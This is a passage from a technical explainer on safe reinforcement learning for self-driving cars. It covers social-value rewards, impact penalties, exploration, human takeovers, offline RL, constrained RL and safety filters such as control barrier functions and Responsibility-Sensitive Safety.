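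*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a larger model of human driving as the anchor. On a Waymo benchmark of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, the method scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play. For pedestrians and cyclists, the score rose from 0.648 to 0.729. With the anchor in place, removing the reward for reaching the goal made the driving even more realistic.

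A policy can drive realistically and still be inconsiderate to others. Chang and colleagues found that the benchmark can penalise a safe alternative to the recorded path and give credit for repeating errors in the recordings. People also cut in and tailgate, so a policy anchored to human driving may learn to do the same.

### Weighing other people's costs

The braking term protects one follower from one kind of harm. A broader remedy uses *social value orientation*, a psychological measure of how much people care about their own outcomes relative to those of others. It can be written as an angle $\varphi$, as in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022):

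$$R = \cos\varphi \; r_{\text{ego}} + \sin\varphi \; r_{\text{social}}$$

At 0° the car counts only its own reward, and at 90° it counts only that of others. In the lane-change example, $r_{\text{ego}}$ is 2 seconds gained and $r_{\text{social}}$ is 2.5 seconds lost. Pulling out scores higher than staying behind the lorry only if $\tan\varphi < 2/2.5$, which means $\varphi$ is below about 39°. A car that weighed both equally, at 45°, would stay behind the lorry. The 2022 paper reports that neither 0° nor 90° gives the best result for traffic as a whole. *RACE-SM* (2024) uses the same idea in a reward for merging from a ramp.

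Such rewards can produce helpful behaviour. In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021), one car slows down to open a gap for a merging vehicle, while the cars ahead speed up to make room. The slowing car also delays the drivers behind it, who may not be able to see why. Whether $r_{\text{social}}$ accounts for that delay depends on whose outcomes it includes and how it measures them. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the reward was based on everyone's average speed, but the cars still stopped on the ramp and stranded the people inside them.

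### Penalising impact in general

An *impact penalty* is an attempt to avoid listing every possible harm. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write it as

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t)$$

$R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designers wrote. The baseline $b_t$ is the state the world would be in if the car had followed some default behaviour, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_t$ is from that baseline, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The reasoning is that people have already arranged the world largely to suit themselves, so a big change is probably unwelcome even if no designer thought of it.

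For an office-cleaning robot, doing nothing is a sensible baseline, because the vase stays on its table. On a road, every obvious choice has a problem:

| Baseline | Problem on a road |
|---|---|
| The scene at the start of the drive | Other traffic moves anyway, so the car pays for changes it didn't cause |
| The car does nothing | A moving car that nobody steers soon crashes, so avoiding the crash counts as impact |
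| The car stops in its lane | The driver behind has to stop too |
| The car isn't there | On a busy road, almost any merge affects somebody |
| A careful default driver | Someone has to design this driver, and its lane may end |

Using stopping as the baseline can make the penalty favour the wrong behaviour, even though stopping seems cautious. Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind it are both travelling at 25 m/s, and in the baseline both come to a halt. If the ego vehicle drives on normally, the follower's speed differs from the baseline by 25 m/s. If the ego vehicle slows to 15 m/s for no reason and the follower has to slow with it, the difference is only 15 m/s. A penalty on any difference in speed would therefore favour holding up the driver behind. Hesitation can also be dangerous. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a policy set to drive cautiously collided slightly more often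 than one set to drive normally.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares several baselines in small grid worlds, including a *stepwise* baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing from this moment on. According to *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), this avoids giving a robot an incentive to rescue a vase, collect its reward and then get rid of the vase to restore the baseline. Driving creates another difficulty, because the car behind brakes only after the agent's car has pulled out. To catch such delayed effects, computing the penalty requires simulating what comes next, and Lindner and colleagues note that an existing method simulates the agent taking no further action. A car that pulled out and then did nothing would soon crash. Lindner and colleagues call the choice of a safe baseline for tasks that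 need continuous control an open problem.

The choice of difference measure, $d$, also affects which harms are penalised. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach, so it captures lasting damage such as a broken vase. If the agent forces another driver to brake hard, that driver is back at full speed a few seconds later, so this measure would probably record almost no impact.

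Even with a good baseline, too large a penalty can stop a car from ever merging. Suppose joining a highway earns 10 points, and the best available gap slows the following car by 2 m/s. With a penalty of $\lambda$ points per m/s of slowing, the car merges only if $\lambda$ is below 5. If the best gap at rush hour slows the following car by 5 m/s, the limit falls to 2. A car with $\lambda = 3$ would then merge at midday but wait on the ramp at rush hour. Lindner and colleagues warn against just lowering $\lambda$ until the agent starts to act, because it may jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. The waiting car also holds up everyone behind it on the ramp, and if the baseline is a stopped car, that delay counts as no impact.

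## How a policy gets experience without crashing

A car that waits on the ramp at rush hour also gets no data on which gaps it could have taken safely. Exploration is meant to prevent this. Suppose a policy's first attempt at a four-second gap ends in a collision because the other driver was speeding. If the policy always chose the action with the best record so far, it would never take a four-second gap again, and it would get no new data to correct its estimate of the risk.

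### How randomness enters the driving

Many policies output a probability for every available action, and the training code draws one at random. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, gave simulated cars a choice of 7 accelerations and 13 steering angles, which makes 91 combinations. Training raises the probability of combinations that led to high returns, so the driving becomes less varied. To keep this from happening too early, developers often add a small bonus for *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

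$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,\log \pi(a \mid o)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability of action $a$ after observation $o$. Entropy is 0 when the policy gives one action a probability of 1, and about 4.5 when it gives all 91 combinations the same probability. Cornelisse and colleagues multiplied the entropy by 0.0001, so the bonus was tiny next to the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. But they warn that a policy that explores too little may receive mostly penalties early on and learn to freeze.

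A policy that outputs a steering angle directly needs another source of variety. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, added noise $x_t$ to the steering and speed that their network chose:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta(\mu - x_t) + \sigma\epsilon_t$$

At each step, $\epsilon_t$ is a new random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ scales it. $\theta$ sets how quickly the noise returns to its average, $\mu$. In simulation the team used $\theta = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.4$. If $\mu$ is 0, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.44, which is large on a steering scale from −1 to 1. Kendall and colleagues adjusted the noise for their real car. They note that larger noise covers more situations, but a safety driver can anticipate the car's movements more easily if the noise is small and fades quickly.

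An untrained policy has not yet learned anything that would limit its random actions. When Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator removes vehicles at their first collision, most last fewer than ten steps, or one second. In Kendall and colleagues' tests on a real road, random driving needed a takeover every 7.35 metres on average, whereas driving straight at a constant speed needed one every 22.7 metres.

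A policy can also take a long time to become skilled. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their Gigaflow policy on a highway where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, equivalent to about a year of driving, the vehicles still left their lanes and crashed. They all got through reliably only after 100 billion steps, or roughly 950 years of driving.

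### How many crashes a training run contains

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their policy for 2 billion steps, with ten steps to each second of driving, or about 55,600 hours. The finished policy crashed about once every 30 minutes. Even if it had driven that well from the start, it would have crashed about 111,000 times during training, counting a collision between two vehicles twice. The true number must be higher, because the policy began by driving at random. If vehicles crashed once a second during the first 1% of training, that would add two million crashes.

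At an average of 30 km/h, the same run would cover about 1.7 million km. Cornelisse and colleagues cite human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. At those rates, human drivers would crash between 2 and 67 times over that distance.

Driving in a simulator is cheap. Gigaflow's largest policies drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days, at less than $5 per million km, so the driving for one training run cost less than $8,000. Gigaflow, like the Tartu simulator, deliberately included some drivers who lost very little reward by crashing. This gives the policy practice with reckless drivers, which nobody could arrange on a public road. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 49% of collisions late in training involved a vehicle whose collision weight was in the lowest tenth of the range, compared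 with about 19% if the weights had made no difference.

### A person who takes over

One way to train a real vehicle is to put a human supervisor in charge of it. The supervisor's action replaces the policy's whenever the supervisor intervenes:

$$a_{\text{applied}} = I\,a_{\text{human}} + (1 - I)\,a_{\text{policy}}$$

$I$ is 1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise. If the policy steers 5° left towards a cyclist and the supervisor steers 10° right, the vehicle steers 10° right. A safety filter can make similar corrections automatically.

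In 2018, Kendall and colleagues were the first to demonstrate deep RL (RL with a many-layered neural network) on a full-size vehicle. They used a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric car, on 250 metres of private road. The reward was forward speed, and a practice drive ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The return therefore measured roughly how far the car got without help.

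The team had already tuned the learning settings in a simulator. Their best version, which used compressed camera images, learned to drive the whole road after 11 practice drives. These took 15 minutes and covered less than 200 metres in total. A version that used raw images took 35 drives and still needed one takeover when tested.

The safety driver sometimes had to take over because someone else wanted to use the road, not because the policy had driven badly. The policy would have learned from these takeovers as if they were its own failures, so the team included an "undo" command that discarded the drive and restored the network to its earlier state.

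Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used human takeovers to train an unmanned ground vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University. Their method, H-DSAC, has no hand-written reward. When the supervisor intervenes, H-DSAC assigns a value of +1 to the human's action and −1 to the action the policy proposed. It then spreads these values to other steps, as is usual in RL, so that a step is worth more if it leads to valuable steps.

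The vehicle trained on one route for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second. The paper reports this as about two hours, but 100,000 steps at that rate take 2.8 hours. For the first 10,000 steps the vehicle drove almost at random, and the supervisor took over frequently. Takeovers then became rarer, but increased again at around 50,000 steps, when the vehicle began to meet pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. By about 80,000 steps it could complete the route without help. In tests on a second campus route, it steered around an obstacle and got through a busy junction.

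Li and colleagues counted crashes in a separate simulator experiment:

| Method | Training steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a widely used RL algorithm | 1,000,000 | 45,120 | 45 | 44% |
| DSAC, without a human | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 7.4 | 77% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 32 | 0.64 | 83% |
| Human driving only | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 | 97% |

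During training, H-DSAC crashed only slightly more often than the human did when driving alone. But the human was driving for about 30% of H-DSAC's training steps, and the finished policy failed on 17% of test drives.

The campus result is weak evidence about cars at road speed. Li and colleagues don't report their vehicle's speed, but a supervisor can let a policy steer at random only if there is time to correct it. At the Twizy's limit of 10 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds. At 50 km/h it travels 21 metres and has 25 times the kinetic energy. In that time, a swerve with a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² would also move it 5.6 metres sideways, more than the width of a lane. So the random early phase would have to take place somewhere else, or the policy would have to start with some skill.

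Other researchers allow crashes during training but make them harmless, which isn't possible on a city street. In *ReBound* (2026), a vehicle learned on a physical laboratory track and recovered from its collisions without anyone resetting it. Its driving improved substantially after about 600 practice drives, while a comparison method was still colliding late in training. On a second track, the trained vehicle averaged about 2 m/s.

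### Takeovers that come too late

Kendall and colleagues expected the training signal to weaken as the policy improved, because takeovers would become rarer. Gigaflow has a similar problem with uneventful driving, and discards up to 80% of its samples because they would barely change the policy. This waste matters little in a simulator, but on a real car somebody has to supervise every uneventful hour.

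The timing of a takeover matters too, because a late one raises the return under Kendall and colleagues' reward. The car earns reward for distance until the driver acts, and at 10 km/h each second of delay adds 2.8 metres. This may partly explain why ending drives early, before the car was in serious trouble, produced better policies in their simulator.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies delays in a supervisor's interventions during imitation learning. In one example, a robot veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor intervenes just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

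An earlier method labels the steps just before the supervisor takes over as bad and all others as good. Suppose a car starts to drift 20 steps before the supervisor takes over. If the method labels only the last 5 steps as bad, it labels the first 15 steps of the drift as good driving. If it labels the last 30 as bad, it penalises 10 steps in which the car did nothing wrong. When the supervisor misses an error, the method labels the whole error as good driving.

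Delays occurred naturally in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Supervisors sometimes failed to react, waited to see whether the car would recover, or took over too late to prevent a crash. The researchers therefore asked them to rate each takeover on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or that they couldn't prevent. A model then learned a penalty for each action by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that triggered a takeover should get a higher penalty than one that an equally or more watchful supervisor allowed to continue. The policy learned to imitate the supervisor and to avoid actions with high penalties.

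On a simulated highway, 34% of drives with this method ended early, for example because the car crashed or left the road. The figure was 85% for a standard method that imitates the supervisor's corrections and 100% for the earlier method. At a junction the advantage was much smaller, with 40% of drives ending early against 45% for the imitation method and 44% for the earlier one. When the researchers replaced the ratings with the levels of delay they had planned in advance, the highway figure rose from 34% to 58%.

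These experiments used imitation learning in simple simulators, so they don't measure the effect of delay on RL in a real car. H-DSAC seems vulnerable to the same problem, since it gives a value of −1 to the action that the human overrides, and that action may come well after the original mistake. Spreading the values to earlier steps may correct part of the problem.

### Learning only from recorded driving

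*Offline RL* learns from a fixed set of recordings, without any new driving. It calculates the reward for what happened in them, so unlike imitation, it can favour a rare recorded manoeuvre that worked well over a common but mediocre one.

To do this, it trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In its simplest form, training moves the estimate towards

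$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the recorded next situation. But $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take there, and the recordings may contain nothing like it. The critic's estimate is then a guess.

Errors in these guesses don't average out, because the policy looks for the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten unrecorded manoeuvres are all worth exactly 0, and the critic's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average. The policy will prefer that manoeuvre, and the formula will carry the error back into the estimates for earlier steps. In ordinary RL the car would try the manoeuvre, find that it was worth 0 and lower the estimate. Offline RL can't make this correction, because it avoids the danger of exploration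 by learning only from recorded driving.

Recordings also contain few crashes. Cornelisse and colleagues note that the human drivers in Waymo's public dataset rarely or never collide or leave the road. A critic trained on such data would have few examples of the outcomes that are most important to predict.

The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to recorded actions. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, argue that this isn't enough in traffic, because a manoeuvre may be common in the recordings but not in combination with what other road users were doing. Their method, ICDP, separates the two effects:

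$$\Delta = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(\tau_e \mid s)}{p(\hat\tau_e \mid s)}}_{\text{unusual path}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(\tau_a \mid s, \tau_e)}{p(\tau_a \mid s, \hat\tau_e)}}_{\text{unusual combination}}$$

Here $\tau_e$ is the ego vehicle's recorded path, $\hat\tau_e$ is the path the policy proposes, and $\tau_a$ is how the other road users moved. Suppose the recorded driver waited at a merge, and the car in the next lane kept its speed. In similar recordings, that car keeps its speed 90% of the time when the ego vehicle waits, but only 10% of the time when it pulls out. If the policy proposes pulling out, the "unusual combination" term is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$, however common pulling out is in general. If the term exceeds a set tolerance, ICDP subtracts a penalty from the proposal's value. Because ICDP estimates the term with two classifiers, one of which receives only the ego vehicle's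 path, it doesn't have to predict how the other driver would respond.

Selim and colleagues compared ICDP with imitation and with offline RL without the interaction penalty. The table shows nuPlan's closed-loop scores out of 100, averaged over ten versions of each policy saved during training.

| nuPlan test set | Traffic | Imitation | Offline RL | ICDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Non-reactive | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
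| Validation | Reactive | 82.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Hard | Non-reactive | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Hard | Reactive | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Random | Non-reactive | 92.0 | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Random | Reactive | 82.7 | 83.0 | 86.3 |

Offline RL without the penalty was at most two points better than imitation and sometimes worse. ICDP's clearest gains were in reactive traffic on the hard and random sets. Its other gains are difficult to distinguish from the variation between saved versions, which had a standard deviation of up to two points.

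Selim and colleagues also ran ICDP on a full-scale autonomous truck on a snow-covered test track. The truck followed a vehicle ahead, drove while another vehicle overtook it, and took curves with no traffic nearby. They describe the results as qualitative and give no error counts for the truck or comparison with an imitation policy. The trials therefore show that ICDP can control a truck in these conditions, but not that offline RL made it safer. They propose next to fine-tune the policy on feedback from its own driving, which would again raise the question of where it can safely make mistakes.

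### Exploring in simulation, then freezing the policy

Developers can also let the policy make its mistakes in a simulator and then freeze it, so the network stops changing before the car reaches the road. They can switch off the random noise as well, as Kendall and colleagues did in their test drives. A frozen policy no longer explores, but the simulator's errors first show up on the road.

The Tartu team met this problem when it moved its policies from one simulator to another. Early versions made no meaningful progress in CARLA because the cars there responded differently, so the policies steered too much or too little. The team solved this by varying each training car's response to steering and acceleration commands by up to 10% and hiding the variation from the policy.

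The same policies are still not ready for the real car in Tartu, partly because they trained with perfect information about nearby vehicles. Real sensors make errors and can't detect objects behind walls. The team plans to add sensor errors and hidden objects to the simulator so that policies can learn to allow for both.

### Whether fleet updates count as exploration

A company can also retrain a frozen policy after incidents and send the new version to its cars. Retraining can take minutes. Cornelisse and colleagues took 13 simulated scenes that their policy handled perfectly and moved the goals behind the cars. The share of cars that reached their goals fell to 54%, and 15 minutes of training on those scenes raised it to 100%. But they tested the new version only on the same 13 scenes, so the result doesn't show whether it could reach goals behind the cars in other scenes or still drove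 as well in ordinary ones.

Under a narrow definition, this cycle isn't exploration, because a frozen policy with its noise switched off never tries an action that looks worse just to learn from it. Its mistakes may be dangerous, but the company did not add them to help it learn.

A company and its cars, considered together, also learn by trial and error. The company releases a policy without knowing how it will behave in every situation, observes the results and changes the policy. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day would need 50 days on average to encounter a failure that happens once per 10 million km. If simulation doesn't reproduce that failure, the company learns about it from an incident on a public road, possibly involving people who never agreed to take part in the trial.

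The broader answer is more useful for deciding how to release an update, because switching off the noise does not reduce this risk. Suppose an update introduces a failure that happens once per 100,000 km, and the company needs a week to notice it and withdraw the update. If all 1,000 cars have the new version, about 14 failures are expected in that week, compared with 0.7 if only 50 cars have it.

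## Constraints and filters that limit what a policy may do

Sending an update to a few cars first limits how many people a bad policy can hurt. Developers can also limit what the policy itself may do. In *constrained RL*, they train the policy under a cap on the average harm it may cause. They can also add a *safety filter*, a separate component that tests each action or path the policy outputs for safety and replaces any that fail.

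### Training under a limit

Constrained RL counts harm separately from the reward. The training code adds up a *cost*, such as 1 for every crash, and the developers set a limit $d$ on the average cost per drive, $J_C(\pi)$:

$$\max_\pi\, J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The most common way to solve this, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is the *Lagrangian method*. It trains the policy to maximise

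$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. Whenever the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises. When the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero. If each crash costs 1, then $\lambda$ is a crash penalty that adjusts itself, and the developers only have to choose an acceptable crash rate.

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary RL selects the first because its return is higher, even though it breaks the limit. With a penalty weight $\lambda$, the Lagrangian method scores them at $90 - 4\lambda$ and $70 + 3\lambda$, so training favours the first until $\lambda$ passes about 2.9. Once training switches to the second, the cost is under the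 limit, so $\lambda$ starts to fall and the first may score higher again. The car's policy can therefore break the limit repeatedly during training, so the method cannot be relied on to protect a car that learns on a real road.

The limit also applies only to the average number of crashes per trip. Suppose a city has 100 equally popular routes and the limit is 0.01 crashes per trip. A policy that drives 99 routes without crashing but crashes every time on the last one meets the limit exactly. Checking the average takes many trips, because a policy that crashes on 2% of trips, twice the limit, still has a 13% chance of completing 100 trips without a crash.

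*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods at simulated junctions without traffic lights. In the table, a violation is a drive that ended in a collision or a similar safety failure, and a frozen drive is one that ran out of time because the car made too little progress.

| Method | Average return | Violations | Frozen drives |
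|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL (an algorithm called SAC) | 61.1 | 21.1% | 3.5% |
| Lagrangian method | 28.1 | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Lagrangian method with a separate $\lambda$ for each situation | 41.8 | 13.6% | 22.1% |
| Learned safety layer | 47.8 | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| RUDC-T | 115.0 | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| RUDC-T without its filter | 106.9 | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| RUDC-T with a fixed filter | −175.3 | 4.6% | 86.2% |

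The Lagrangian method cut violations by almost nine percentage points, but frozen drives rose by almost ten, so the share of successful drives hardly changed (75.4% before, 74.5% after). Giving each situation its own $\lambda$ didn't reduce violations here and made the car freeze more often, although it should help with the problem of the hundredth route.

One reason for the remaining violations may be that the limit was looser than it looks. Each collision had a cost of 5 and the limit was 0.2, which would allow one collision in 25 drives if costs were not discounted. Because the method discounts later costs, a collision ten seconds ahead counts as only 1.8, so the limit would allow one such collision in about nine drives.

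RUDC-T, Li and colleagues' method, trains the policy to maximise the average of its worst quarter of outcomes and adds a filter. Even without the filter, it had fewer violations than the Lagrangian method, and the filter removed more than half of those that remained. A policy that meets its limit in the training traffic may still exceed it in other traffic. In a harder test, an unprotected left turn through denser traffic, violations rose to 7.9% for RUDC-T, 23.1% for the Lagrangian method and 35.3% for plain RL.

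### How a safety filter works

A filter runs at every time step:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as accelerating at 2 m/s².
2. A model predicts where the ego vehicle and the other road users would go next.
3. If the prediction meets the safety conditions, the car carries out the action. If it doesn't, the filter substitutes another one, such as braking.

A filter intervenes automatically, as a human supervisor does by taking over. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, distinguish filters by how they intervene. *Masking* removes unsafe actions from the available options before the policy chooses. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a fallback, often full braking. *Projection* finds the safe action closest to the proposed one, so a slightly unsafe action gets a small correction.

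A *shield* applies formal rules, often by masking. Gu's model checker can build one before training by collecting every combination of situation and action that avoids collisions and keeps the car on the road. RL then chooses only among these combinations. The shield still permits some poor driving, such as waiting at a junction for almost the whole time allowed before turning left, so RL must find the efficient options. If no safe sequence of actions exists, the search returns "no result", and it can be hard to tell whether sensor error or the control logic is the cause.

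A *control barrier function* (CBF) suits continuous actions such as steering and braking. It is a safety margin $h$ that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For example, $h$ could be the gap to an obstacle minus the smallest gap allowed. The filter accepts an action only if the margin shrinks by no more than a fixed share $\eta$ in one step:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_k)$$

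Here $x_k$ is the situation at step $k$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and ten steps a second, a car with 10 metres of margin may approach the obstacle at up to 10 m/s, and a car with 2 metres of margin at up to 2 m/s. The car can get close to the safety limit, but it must slow down as the margin shrinks, so $h$ never drops below zero. If the proposed action fails the test, the filter projects it onto the set of actions that pass.

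Such a filter can keep even a poor policy from colliding in simulation. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a deliberately undertrained RL policy averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions per 30-second run across four traffic scenarios without the filter, and none with it.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed rules that any planner, learned or not, could follow. They work at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, and call the model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

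- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

For the first rule, RSS calculates how far a car has to stay behind the one in front:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

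Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a$ during that time and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

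Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40 \text{ m}$$

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified the rules for following and oncoming cars.

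To use RSS as a filter, a developer can calculate the highest acceleration permitted with respect to each nearby vehicle and cap the policy's acceleration at the lowest of these values. The lane change in the earlier example, 12.5 metres ahead of a car doing 25 m/s, would fail because RSS would require about 83 metres with the same response time and braking limits. RSS still allows some inconvenience to other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that a lane change must never make anyone else adjust, because a car that obeyed it would block traffic.

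Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to guarantee that the car never causes a crash, but not that it is never in one. A car on a motorway with vehicles on all sides can't escape if one of them swerves into it, and it could avoid all such situations only by staying parked.

### Where filters break

A filter depends on accurate measurements. In the 40-metre example, if the front car is travelling at 18 m/s but the sensors report 20, its braking distance is 20 metres instead of 25. The rear car is then following almost 5 metres too closely, although the filter classifies the gap as safe. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the filter cannot take that pedestrian into account. Measurements can also arrive late. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) developed shields that allow for delay and tested them in CARLA.

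The prediction also relies on assumptions about other drivers. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap grows from 40 to 45 metres. Assuming the worst isn't practical, because a front car that could stop instantly would require a gap of 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values, but the front car could still brake harder than the regulated value. The filter in RUDC-T assumes that other vehicles hold their speed and direction, although drivers at a junction often change both.

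The CBF inequality covers only the next step, so it can let a car reach a state where no safe action is left because its brakes are too weak. For example, a car with 10 metres of margin may approach at 10 m/s. A tenth of a second later it has 9 metres of margin and may approach at only 9 m/s, so it would have to brake at 10 m/s². The cars in Xu and colleagues' simulations can brake at no more than 6 m/s².

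Xu and colleagues address this problem with a filter that looks further ahead. It accepts an action only if every vehicle could still brake to a standstill along its route afterwards without touching another vehicle or the road edge, so braking is always available as a fallback. In simulations of a real roundabout and junction, the filter prevented every collision. With recorded roundabout traffic (1,264 vehicles over 115 km), the filtered policies again had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

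A distance of 115 km is far too short to measure a crash rate, so the proof behind the filter is the stronger evidence. But the proof assumes that all vehicles cooperate and broadcast their positions and routes without delay, which human drivers don't do.

Two safety limits can also conflict, so developers have to decide in advance which one takes priority. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes a pedestrian suddenly stepping out in front of a car whose acceleration and braking are capped. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the pedestrian is 25 metres ahead, it has to brake at 4.5 m/s² to stop in time. With a cap of 3 m/s², it needs 37.5 metres. In the paper's toy experiment, a policy trained with only the cap hit pedestrians more often than the expert it had learned from.

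A stricter filter can stop the car from driving. With a fixed filter, RUDC-T froze on 86.2% of drives, succeeded on 9.2%, and committed about as many violations as the full method. The car also gathered little useful experience because it was nearly stationary for much of its training.

The full version avoids this by comparing the estimates of five critics, the networks that predict returns. It tightens the filter when the policy is very uncertain and loosens it in roughly the 95% of situations where uncertainty is lowest. This worked well in the tests, but the filter also loosens when the policy is confident and wrong, which is when it should be strict.

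### Policies that depend on their filter

A filter that prevents crashes during training can also keep the policy from learning to avoid them. Suppose a policy outputs an acceleration of 1, 2 or 3 m/s² towards a stopped car, and the filter replaces each one with braking at 4 m/s². The result and the reward are the same each time, so the reward doesn't teach the policy to brake without the filter. The planners that drove worse without NAVSIM's simulated controller may have had a similar problem.

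Developers can make the policy's own proposals matter by penalising corrections:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{policy}} - a_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

Here $a_{\text{policy}}$ is the proposed action, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the action the filter allowed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. In the example, the policy now loses more reward for proposing to accelerate at 3 m/s² than at 1 m/s², and loses none for proposing to brake at 4 m/s².

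The clearest comparison comes from a simple navigation task, not from driving. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, and tested it in 1,000 random layouts. They penalized the robot both for proposing unsafe actions and for having its actions corrected.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
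|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained with a filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained with no protection. Adding the filter to the penalty raised success in unfiltered driving by less than one point, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement there. The filter mainly helped by preventing safety violations during training.

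The size of the penalty affects how much a policy's return depends on the safety filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum return of 250. At a penalty of $\alpha = 0.1$, the return was 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it. At $\alpha = 10$, it was 210.7 in both cases. All the policies still broke safety limits without the filter, so an unchanged return doesn't show that a policy is safe on its own. This is a problem for a proposal in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) to shield the policy early in training and gradually lift the shield as it learns.

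Xu and colleagues trained driving policies without a filter but penalised any action after which the vehicles could no longer all brake safely to a standstill. On the map used for training, these policies had 0.05 collisions per kilometre, compared with 0.86 for policies with a conventional penalty for short times to collision. On an unfamiliar map the figures were 0.59 and 1.27. The penalty greatly reduced collisions, but the rate on the unfamiliar map is still too high to do without a filter.

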